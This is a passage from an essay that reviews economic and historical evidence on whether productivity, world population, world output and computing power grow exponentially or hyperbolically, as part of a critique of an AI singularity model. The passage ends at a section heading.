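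One objection is that ideas cross borders, so a country's growth depends on research elsewhere. Jones replies that combining the four countries doesn't change the result, because research effort rose in all of them and productivity growth rose in none. A more serious weakness is the measure of research, since official statistics leave out much of what an economist would call research. Jones notes in his 2016 chapter that Walmart and Goldman Sachs reported doing none. If unrecorded research grew more slowly than recorded research, total research effort rose less than fivefold. But in these models even a doubling of research effort should have doubled productivity growth, and productivity growth came nowhere near doubling.

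The models could survive if some other force had cancelled the effect of the extra researchers. That force would have had to strengthen exponentially, at just the right rate, for decades. Jones considers this implausible and changes the equation instead:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is productivity, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more. The earlier models assume that φ is 1. Jones assumes that it is below 1, so productivity's growth rate, δL/A^(1−φ), falls as knowledge accumulates unless the number of researchers keeps rising. In the long run, this rate equals the growth rate of L divided by 1 − φ. If φ is 0.5, for example, a research workforce that grows by 1% a year produces productivity growth of 2% a year.

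On this account, steady exponential growth depends on a steady increase in research effort. If productivity is growing at 2% a year and the number of researchers stops rising, growth falls to 1% after 1/((1 − φ) × 0.02) years, which is 100 years if φ is 0.5 and 50 years if φ is 0. The same formula with the sign of 1 − φ reversed gives the time to a singularity.

The implied exponent can therefore be 1 even when the true feedback exponent is below 1, if growing research effort makes up the difference. This matters for the first stage of Kendiukhov's model, where engineers of fixed intelligence improve AI at a constant percentage rate. In Jones's equation, a fixed research effort would produce slowing growth, so a steady rate would require ever more engineers.

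The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, and other sources of past growth have limits too. Americans born in 1880 received about seven years of schooling and those born in 1950 about 13, but schooling has nearly levelled off for later generations. Jones estimates that rising education added about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per worker between 1940 and 1980.

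Better use of talent also contributed to growth. The share of US doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94% in 1960 to 62% in 2008. Jones and colleagues attribute 15–20% of the growth in output per worker over those years to the opening of skilled occupations to other groups. An economy can make gains like these only once, so constant 2% growth is not a safe forecast even if it describes the past well.

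### What differences between countries show

Kendiukhov also cites Easterly and Levine as evidence that the economy grows exponentially. Easterly and Levine (2001), in *It's Not Factor Accumulation*, are mainly concerned with why some countries are richer or grow faster than others. They set out five facts:

1. TFP accounts for most of the differences between countries in income and growth. The accumulation of capital and other inputs accounts for less.
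2. Countries' incomes diverge over the long run.
3. Countries that accumulate inputs quickly tend to keep doing so, but fast growth does not persist in the same way, and growth paths vary widely.
4. Economic activity is highly concentrated, and all the factors of production flow to the richest areas.
5. National policies are closely associated with long-run growth rates.

None of these facts describes the shape of a growth curve. The third, the low persistence of growth rates, comes closest, and it complicates the claim that economies in general grow exponentially. Low persistence could mean that all countries share one underlying growth rate with large random shocks around it, or that each country's underlying rate changes over time.

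Jones's 1995 tests suggest that the second explanation is right for at least some countries. Between 1950 and 1988, annual growth in output per person slowed by about 1.8 percentage points a decade in Japan and 1.5 in Germany, probably because both had been catching up after the war. A single exponential fits the US much better than either country.

Incomes per person can diverge when countries grow exponentially at different rates. If one country grows by 2% a year and another by 1%, the ratio of the first country's income to the second's increases 2.7-fold in a century. Incomes would also diverge if the leading countries grew hyperbolically and the others did not, so divergence is not evidence for one curve over the other.

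Differences in growth rates between countries can make their combined output appear to grow hyperbolically. Take two economies of equal size, one growing at 1% a year and the other at 3%. Their combined output grows by 2% at first, but the faster economy gradually makes up more of the total, and after 50 years the combined rate is 2.46%. The implied exponent is 1.19, although neither economy has accelerated. Applying the test to world output requires allowing for this effect.

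The fourth fact is more relevant to feedback. Capital and labour don't flow towards poor areas, as they should if extra capital and labour earned less where they were already plentiful. Easterly and Levine conclude that their facts do not support models with diminishing returns, constant returns to scale or a fixed factor of production such as land. That leaves room for increasing returns, which can produce hyperbolic growth if they are strong enough. But they also say that the evidence does not yet decide between theories of TFP growth, so their paper supports hyperbolic growth no more than exponential growth.

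The fifth fact is in tension with Jones's findings. He estimated that a permanent rise of one percentage point in a country's investment rate speeds up growth for only about six years and eventually raises output per person by about 1%. If investment keeps rising for 25 years, however, a series of temporary effects can look like a permanent one, which may explain why studies that compare countries find lasting links between investment and growth. The same could be true of some policies. In a comment on Easterly and Levine's paper, Klenow (2001) agreed with the first four facts and thought that the first and third strongly supported making TFP the focus of growth research.

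In *Comment on 'It's Not Factor Accumulation'*, Paul Romer (2001), whose growth model Jones had tested, describes a move away from the assumption that every country has the same level of technology. This matters for explaining poverty, but it does not help establish the shape of growth at the frontier. The case for exponential growth in income per person rests on Jones's long US series. *It's Not Factor Accumulation* adds very little to that case, but it does give a reason to look closely at TFP.

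### Additive growth

The main argument that growth is slower than exponential comes from Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argues that TFP grows by constant amounts instead of constant percentages, which means a feedback exponent of 0 in the general growth equation.

If US total factor productivity (TFP) is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. The same annual gain amounts to growth of 2.45% at the start, 1.2% after 40 years and 1% after 60. In Philippon's view there is no slowdown to explain, because the annual gains have not shrunk, although economists have long puzzled over the falling growth rate.

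Philippon's simplest test uses data from 1947 to 1983 to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. A straight line and an exponential fit the first period about equally well, but in the later period the straight line stays close to the actual figures while the exponential ends up far too high. Philippon concludes that a good fit to past data is nearly worthless as a test, and that at realistic growth rates it takes at least ten years of new data to tell the two models apart.

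He then repeated the exercise for every year in a longer record, estimating the current trend from past data only and predicting TFP 10 or 20 years ahead. His method was about as sensitive to new data as a 20-year moving average. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a share of average TFP over the sample.

| Data and forecast horizon | Additive model | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|
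| US, 1890–2019, 10 years | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| US, 1890–2019, 20 years | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019, 10 years | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019, 10 years | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The additive model did better than the exponential model in all 23 countries. It also fitted Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 and the exponential model predicted far too much growth.

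In some countries, TFP has not followed a single straight line. Measured in units of US TFP in 1947, the annual gain in TFP fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan. Philippon regards these as real slowdowns, which the exponential model obscures because it shows a slowdown almost everywhere.

#### Why income still curves upward

When TFP grows additively, income grows faster than linearly, because higher productivity makes investment more worthwhile and so raises capital per worker. In the standard model, output per hour eventually grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is TFP and α is capital's share of income. With α at 0.3, the value in Philippon's main data set, output per hour is proportional to A^1.43. Its annual gains keep getting larger, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

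The feedback exponent for output per hour is exactly α, or 0.3. The implied exponent for US income per person since 1950 was 0.58, between this figure and the exponential value of 1. Over longer periods it was slightly above 1. Income per person is therefore a poor series for distinguishing the two models. Philippon found that a quadratic curve fits 130 years of US income per person slightly better than an exponential, but he gives this little weight because he distrusts all such fits.

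The two models differ more in their forecasts. With population held constant, Philippon's additive model predicts that US output in 2060 will be 1.59 times its 2020 level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. The exponential model predicts that it will be 2 times that level, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6.

Philippon's economic argument is about how much one discovery helps with the next. A microscope can lead to new medicines and better health, but exponential growth requires the new medicines to help build better microscopes, which lead to more medicines, and so on. He finds few examples of such a loop outside computing and thinks it is nearly impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

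He also asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. In the exponential model, output per hour today would be twice as high. In the additive model, total output would be about 15% higher, which he finds much easier to believe.

#### Later tests and objections

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) used Bayesian updating to compare the additive and exponential models. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board.) They gave the additive model a 10% chance in 1890 and updated this as each ten-year forecast succeeded or failed. The probability stayed near 10% until the 1970s and then rose almost to 100%. The test could not distinguish the models using only the 1909–1949 data from Robert Solow's 1957 study of growth, so they consider his choice of an exponential model reasonable for its time. They also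 found that professional forecasters' ten-year productivity forecasts look much more like the additive model's than the exponential model's.

Part of the additive model's advantage could come from its treatment of noise. The random shocks to US TFP have been roughly constant in absolute size, so they have shrunk as a percentage of TFP. Philippon puts the standard deviation of TFP growth at 4.9% before the Second World War and 1.5% after it. An exponential model with shocks of a constant percentage size misses this decline, and a test that scores the whole range of predictions penalises it for misjudging the noise as well as the trend.

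Jones and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they compared only the central forecasts, the additive model's mean squared error was still less than half the exponential model's. The additive model also did better when they let the size of the shocks change over time. The noise therefore does not explain the whole result, though it may well explain why the Bayesian comparison favors the additive model so strongly.

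The international evidence is a little less uniform than it first appeared. In the 2026 tests, the additive model forecast better in 22 of the 23 countries. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but in their table of forecast errors the exception is Greece. The evidence from China was ambiguous, because TFP there went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980. In the later working-paper version, Jones and colleagues limit their main claim, that growth is "conditionally additive", to the US and describe the international series as consistent with it.

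The result also depends on the definition of TFP. US TFP follows Philippon's straight line when the measure includes the gains from better education. When it excludes those gains, annual increases in TFP shrink somewhat over time, although the change is not statistically significant. Economists can also express TFP as a multiplier on labour alone, which raises it to the power 1/(1−α). This conversion turns a straight line into an upward curve and moves the feedback exponent from 0 to 0.3 without any change in the economy.

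Additive growth doesn't remove the puzzle about research either. Jones and colleagues infer from their result that φ, the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, is close to zero, but this follows only if research effort is constant. If φ were zero and the number of researchers grew exponentially, TFP would also grow exponentially. If TFP has grown in a straight line while research effort rose several times over, φ must be well below zero. Philippon accepts that his model doesn't explain the falling productivity of research.

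The breaks between the straight lines are the most important qualification. Philippon's US series needs one around 1933, when the annual gain rises from 0.017 to 0.057 on a scale where TFP was 1 in 1890. The second figure looks too low, since it would bring TFP to only about 6.7 by 2019 and the series ends near 8. Jones and colleagues later put the gain at about 0.07. With either figure, comparing the periods before and after the break gives an implied exponent of about 1.1, which is close to exponential growth, even though growth within each period looks additive.

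A series of straight lines with enough breaks can fit almost any curve, so Jones and colleagues allowed the additive model only one break and the exponential model two. The additive model still performed better. The historical explanation for the break is more doubtful. Philippon attributes it to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine, and relies on earlier research describing 1929–1941 as the most technologically progressive years in US history. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, built new productivity estimates for 1899–1941 and rejected the claim that TFP grew fastest in the 1930s. They also found that growth came from many sectors and sources of innovation. Their results weaken the case for tying a lasting rise in annual gains to one decade or one group of technologies, but do not rule out such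 a rise.

Using British income per person as a rough proxy for productivity, Philippon finds two earlier breaks, around 1650 and 1830. He suggests that a new technological era has a roughly 0.5–1% chance of beginning in any year, and that its annual gain depends on the level of TFP when it begins. TFP was growing by about 0.35%, 0.82% and 3.3% a year at the start of the three eras. Growth slowed within each era, but each era started with faster growth than the one before, so even in this additive account TFP curves upward on a log scale over several centuries.

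## World population and output over thousands of years

World population and output grew at increasing percentage rates for most of the past ten thousand years, which is the strongest historical evidence for a hyperbolic reading of growth. These series also cover far more doublings than modern income data. By Roodman's figures, gross world product, the total output of all countries, rose in constant dollars from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. That is more than 15 doublings, compared with about four for US income per person since 1870.

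### The doomsday equation

The most famous hyperbolic fit describes world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of it, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces a logistic curve. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature, and each new member makes the coalition stronger. So they let the growth rate rise as a power of population and estimated the power from the data. The result was:

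N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is world population and t is the year. The feedback exponent is 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. The typical error was 7%. The authors calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the singularity to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

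Von Foerster's equation puts the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, which corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026. The formula was tongue-in-cheek, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the university's alumni association, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. World population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, but the equation gives 179 billion one year before the singularity.

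The table compares the curve with actual population. The figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded modern estimates. Each growth rate is the yearly average over the following decade.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
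| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The growth rate fell below the curve's in the 1970s, but population was already above the curve and stayed there until the mid-1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that it was still above the curve in 1994, halfway from the paper to doomsday. Anyone who checked only the population level would have seen a good fit for about 20 years after the acceleration had stopped. Between 1968 and 2020 the implied exponent was about 0.1, close to linear growth.

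### More people, more ideas

Kremer, an economist, gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. His model starts from an equation for output:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is technology, p is population and T is land, which is fixed. The exponent α is below 1, so extra people on the same land lower income per person. The feedback then works in three steps:

1. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when income is below it. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer people. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.
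2. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. The growth rate of technology is therefore gp, where g is research productivity per person.
3. Putting these together, the growth rate of population is gp/(1 − α). It is proportional to population, so the feedback exponent is 2.

Kremer tested this on population estimates running from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. He regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on population at the start of the period. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more annual growth, and the intercept was almost exactly zero, as the model predicts. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates.

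Taken literally, this coefficient puts the singularity 36 years after 1990, in 2026. This gives the 1960 date less independent support than it seems to, because recent data dominate both fits. Kremer acknowledged that fluctuations at the end of the sample drive his basic regression. When he gave long periods more weight, the coefficient barely changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. He also let the exponent vary, and his four estimates, converted to n, ranged from 1.91 to 2.43. He advised taking them "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of exponents fitted almost equally well.

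The model can still produce hyperbolic growth when new ideas become harder to find. In Jones's research equation, if φ, the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, is below 1, a fixed number of researchers makes slower progress over time. In Kremer's version, each discovery also supports more people, some of whom make further discoveries. If research output is proportional to population and land's share of output is a third, population has a feedback exponent of 2 − (1 − φ)/3. This exponent is 1.67 when φ is zero, and it stays above 1, as hyperbolic growth requires, as long as φ is above −2.

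There is good reason to think that population growth sped up technological progress rather than merely following it. Kremer found that if people had no effect on ideas, φ would have to be about 4 to produce the same population history. With that value, the growth rate of technology should have risen eightfold in the decades after the Second World War, when technology roughly doubled, but nothing like that happened.

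Kremer's other evidence comes from a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and largely ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. The chance of the four regions still inhabited falling in this order at random is 1 in 24.

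The model predicts the ranking of regions better than it predicts their population densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, it needs a feedback coefficient about six times the one in the regression. Even then, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with 0.36 in Kremer's source. The experiment supports the idea that population affects technology, but it doesn't establish the exponent.

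### A random growth model for world output

Roodman chose to model output instead of population, on the grounds that output is a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. In simplified form, his equation is:

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product, s measures how productively the world reinvests its output, B is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a constant rate of decay or growth. The feedback exponent n is 1 + B. Each shock changes the level of output and therefore later growth, so a plague or an early invention can shift the path by centuries.

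Roodman's preferred estimate of B, using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so n is about 1.55. In this model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Even with random shocks, the probability that output never becomes infinite, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69.

The date depends on debatable choices. Roodman used one observation per decade after 1950, because short-term ups and downs in annual data could hide the long-term feedback. With annual data, n falls to 1.43. Starting the series in 1 million BC moves the median date to 2041 with the ten-year data and 2060 with the annual data. All four versions give an n well above 1.

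To test the model, Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given year and checked where the next observation fell in its forecast. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles, in no particular order. But 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 were at low percentiles. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth.

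Roodman's simplest curve, a hyperbola without random shocks that reaches infinity in 2047, implies that output grew about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. A median singularity date of 2047 implies that an economy of 2019's size grows by about 6.5% a year, but growth since 2000 had averaged only 3.7%. Keeping n at 1.55 and starting from the actual growth rate moves the singularity to about 2069.

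Roodman writes that growth over the last 50 years has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. He is unsure whether this is a permanent change or a pause of a century or so. He interprets the infinity in the model as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output rises sharply and then crashes.

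### How much the ancient data can show

The main criticism of this evidence is Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel examined the standard population series and several archaeological data sets, and found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

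Fits by different researchers don't independently confirm one another, because most of them use the same numbers. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's figures with estimates of income to create a series for world output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used DeLong's series and found that growth rates rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. Roodman also used the atlas. Even the economist Angus Maddison, whose income estimates are the standard source, drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

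For ancient times, output figures add little information beyond population figures. Roodman assumed that income per person was $400 in 10,000 BC and earlier, and filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that it rose with population. His output figures for most of the period since 10,000 BC are therefore derived from population figures.

Researchers' population estimates also differ substantially. The 1960 curve gives 95 million people in AD 1, but Kremer's table has 170 million. Roodman used uncertainty ranges of ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. When he reran his model with all the early figures raised or lowered according to their uncertainty, n stayed between 1.49 and 1.62. But this test moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it is a weak check on errors that differ from one date to the next.

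The table applies the implied-exponent test to Kremer's population figures, using the population halfway through each period on a log scale.

| Periods compared | Earlier growth | Later growth | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 and AD 1–1600 | 0.037% | 0.073% | 1.27 |
| AD 1–1600 and 1600–1960 | 0.073% | 0.48% | 2.30 |
| 1650–1800 and 1800–1960 | 0.33% | 0.76% | 1.95 |
| 1960–1970 and 1980–1990 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.72 |

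The exponent in the first row depends heavily on the population figure for AD 1. If the true population was 1.5 times that figure, the exponent falls to 1.05, which is nearly exponential growth. If it was lower by the same factor, the exponent rises to 1.44. Neither error would be surprising for a date that long ago.

Kremer had a partial answer to concerns about bad data. Random errors should make hyperbolic growth harder to find, because underestimating population in one period makes growth in the next look too fast, which links low population to high growth. The errors could still be systematic if the people making the estimates filled the gaps with a theory in mind. But Kremer thought that McEvedy and Jones pictured population as jumping after major inventions and then levelling off, which would count against his model. This makes it unlikely that their atlas was built on an assumption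 of hyperbolic growth, but it doesn't make the early figures accurate enough to measure an exponent.

#### One transition or a long acceleration

Garfinkel argues that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. On this view, growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years, rose over a few centuries and then settled at a higher rate. In the table, the exponent is low before 1600 and high across the break, which is the pattern a single step in the growth rate would produce.

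In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that discarding the unreliable data mostly removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and provides no evidence against it. The data after 1500 are the most reliable, and they show growth speeding up throughout. Christiano also thought that a series of separate exponentials needs more parameters and fits this period badly. In the third row of the table, the exponent for population between 1650 and 1960 is close to 2, which supports his point about acceleration.

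Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would also look like steady acceleration while it was happening, and that the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-off boost in the same period. This is a fair reply, and it means the best data cover the period in which the two accounts make similar predictions. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, called the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

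The disagreement is partly about which hypothesis to test. Garfinkel mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means n = 2. Roodman replied that rejecting n = 2 does not reject every n above 1, and any n above 1 leads to a singularity. In Garfinkel's own regression on population before 1700, the confidence interval for n runs from about 0.8 to 1.5, which rules out 2 but includes both exponential growth (n = 1) and fairly strong hyperbolic growth.

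Garfinkel also suspects that Kremer's mechanism overstates the role of innovation in early growth, much of which came from clearing new land and spreading existing crops and animals. He found that a more recent estimate of one parameter could remove the hyperbolic growth altogether. Roodman cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on US research since 1930 that implies a φ of about −2.1. With land's share at a third, Kremer's exponent n would then be 0.97, too low for hyperbolic growth. But it is a stretch to apply an estimate from modern American research to ancient farmers.

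### Hanson's exponential phases

The economist Robin Hanson put the case for separate phases into a formal model. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted world output since 2 million BC, using DeLong's series with different population estimates for the earliest dates. His preferred version has three phases, each with its own constant doubling time:

- Hunting: 224,000 years.
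- Farming: 909 years, dominant from about 4900 BC.
- Industry: 6.3 years, dominant only from about 2020.

Another parameter for each transition sets how sharply one phase replaces the last. The estimated change to farming is fairly sudden, while the change to industry is very gradual. This gradual change explains how a phase with a 6.3-year doubling time could fit an economy that was then doubling about every 15 years.

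This model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. It also has more freedom to fit the data, with eight free parameters (three starting levels, three growth rates and two transition parameters) compared with the hyperbola's three (scale, exponent and singularity date). A simpler version of Hanson's model, which adds up four exponentials, also has eight parameters and has an average error of 1.8%.

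The model with separate growth phases fits better but has five extra parameters, which are not enough reason to dismiss it. With Hanson's 54 observations, the Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty for complexity, penalizes five extra parameters by about 20 points. The fit improves by at least 90 points on the same scale if the errors are independent. But the errors are not independent, because output stays above or below the fitted curve for centuries at a time, so the real advantage is smaller.

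Hanson also tested his models on data not used to fit them. Fitted to data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. Since 2000, the preferred model has instead overestimated growth, implying a rate of about 5.5% a year by 2020, compared with an average of 3.7% for 2000–2019. Both Hanson's preferred model and Roodman's hyperbola therefore predicted an acceleration that did not occur.

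Past exponential phases do not imply that future growth will be steady. If a new phase speeds up growth by as much as an earlier one did, Hanson's preferred model gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That forecast extrapolates from only three past jumps, including the change from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. Roodman points out that an endless series of ever faster phases would also produce a singularity. If growth comes in phases, it could stay steady until shortly before the next jump, so a constant rate today would be weak evidence against a later acceleration.

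### Why population left the curve

Kremer's full model predicts that rising income, rather than famine or overcrowding, will end hyperbolic population growth. The simple version assumes that population adjusts immediately to better technology, but people can have only so many children, which limits how fast population can grow. While technology improved slowly, population kept up and income per person barely rose. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, people became richer.

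More income means more surviving children when people are poor, but as incomes rise further, time becomes more valuable, especially as women's wages rise, and parents have fewer children and invest more in educating each one. This fall in fertility is the main part of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in 1950–1955 to 2.47 in 2015–2020, according to Roodman. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep the average family at just over two children. Fertility has come close to that level, largely because of prosperity.

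After the demographic transition, more people could still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people. In most rich countries, higher output is now associated with smaller families.

This break can turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth without any change in how research works. Kremer showed this by using the same research equation for both periods, with φ at 0.4 and research output proportional to population to the power 1.2. When population responds to technology, this equation gives a feedback exponent of 2. When population instead grows by 1% a year regardless of technology, technology settles into steady growth of 2% a year.

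The account fits the broad history well, but not every part of it. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, while income per person kept growing at close to its usual 2%. Rising education and a growing share of workers in research may have made up for the slower population growth.

Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, draws a more general conclusion from the break. He and his colleagues Malkov and Khalturina built a population model around Kremer's equation, and it describes growth in two stages, before and after AD 500. He reads the singularity date as an inflection point, after which global development slows for a long time, and he expects no unprecedented acceleration near it. Population growth has slowed this way since the 1960s, but extending the pattern to technology assumes that nothing will replace population growth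 as its driver.

### What could restore the feedback

For hyperbolic growth to resume, the world would need something besides people that produces new ideas and that output can buy. Adding ordinary machines isn't enough, because they raise output but people still have to invent better ones.

Roodman gives a simple example of the full loop. An economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. By the same rule, the generation after that multiplies output by 49.

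This works only if output can increase every important input. Roodman compares an input that grows at its own fixed rate to an anchor dragged along the seabed, which limits a ship's speed without stopping it. In the standard growth models of the 1950s, labour and technology both grew at fixed rates, so output growth had to settle at a steady rate. Human labour has limited growth in this way since the demographic transition.

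AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers. A reader of *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, a blog post about the break in population growth, suggested that machines could give people another way to "replicate" themselves. If AI could do the research that people do, an economy could turn extra output into extra researchers by building computers, which takes far less time than raising and educating children. AI that only helps human researchers would restore part of this feedback, because the number of people would still limit the work that AI could not do.

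## Moore's law and the growth of computing power

Kendiukhov's main evidence for exponential growth in AI comes from computing. The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law, by which the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Kendiukhov cites the historian David Brock's edited collection *Understanding Moore's Law* (2006), which includes a chapter by Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who first described the trend.

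### One law, two doubling times

Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls that he had only a few data points in 1965. They ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a laboratory device with about 60 components, and on a log scale they lay close to a straight line, with the number of components doubling every year. A magazine had asked him to look ten years ahead, so he extended the line to about 60,000 components. His main point was that integrated circuits would become the cheapest way to make electronics. Component counts stayed close to his projection over the next decade.

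In 1975 Moore attributed this growth to larger chips, smaller components, and less wasted space. Nearly half of the progress came from reducing wasted space, and Intel was working on a type of memory chip that had almost none left. Moore therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two. He allowed five years for the change because he knew of several larger memory chips in development. That type of memory turned out to be unreliable, and the slowdown came immediately.

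Moore's law, the standard example of exponential technology, therefore includes a halving of the growth rate. If components per chip doubled every year from 1959 to 1975 and every two years from 1975 to 2004, the implied exponent is 0.93. It is close to 1 because the growth rate only halved while the number of components rose by a factor of about 39,000 between the midpoints of the two periods. Yet yearly doubling up to 2004 would have produced chips with 23,000 times as many components, so even a small departure from 1 can be important in series that grow this much.

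One part of the record, the growth of component density, did speed up. Each new generation of manufacturing technology doubled the density, and for a long time a new generation arrived about every three years. Once companies recognised this pace, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors, which raised density growth from 26% to 41% a year. Moore attributes the change to awareness of the trend, but an analyst with only the growth curve might have attributed it to better chips helping to design their successors.

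### Chips as a stand-in for AI

Moore's chapter is about components on chips and contains no measure of AI. Citing it for the growth of AI means treating hardware as a stand-in for capability, as Kendiukhov does in his calibration. Kendiukhov's 18-month doubling time comes from Moore's colleague David House, who combined the growing number of components with rising clock speeds. But according to Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004. So one of the two reasons for the 18-month figure had disappeared 15 years before Kendiukhov's starting date.

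*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) tested the link between hardware and AI more directly. It measured AI progress by papers, patents and an index that combines many machine-learning benchmarks. These measures all grew roughly exponentially, as hardware has, but far more slowly than the doubling every two years described by Moore's law.

A power law between hardware and capability would produce this result. If capability rises as hardware to the power p, its growth rate is p times that of hardware. With p at one third, Kendiukhov's 46% becomes about 15%, every stage of his model takes three times as long, and the singularity moves from 2031 to 2055. The power law also magnifies curvature. With the same p, a feedback exponent of 1.05 for hardware would become 1.15 for capability. If capability instead rose with the logarithm of hardware, exponential growth in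 hardware would produce only linear growth in capability.

Processor speed can also understate progress, because it does not reflect AI developers' software improvements or the large increase in the number of chips they use.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Ray Kurzweil argued that computing power had grown faster than exponentially over the twentieth century. In 2000 he estimated that it had doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end, a pattern he called a double exponential. Kendiukhov cites these estimates to support the version of his own model in which AI never reaches infinity.

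Kurzweil's doubling times of three, two and one years fit a hyperbola better than a double exponential. A double exponential that matches the first and last would put the doubling time in 1950 at 1.7 years instead of two. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls linearly, as Kurzweil's figures do, and here it would reach zero in 2050, with a feedback exponent of only 1.03. These are round numbers, so they don't establish a singularity in 2050, but they show that the two curves differ little even over a century.

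Kurzweil applied the same idea to the economy. In a 2001 essay he expected US growth to exceed 3.5% a year, with the underlying long-term rate continuing "at a double exponential rate". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checked this against data for 2002 to 2024 and found growth above 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil has since argued that official output figures leave out most of the value of free digital products. That may be true, but it makes his claim about the economy much harder to test.

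### Four curves for six technologies

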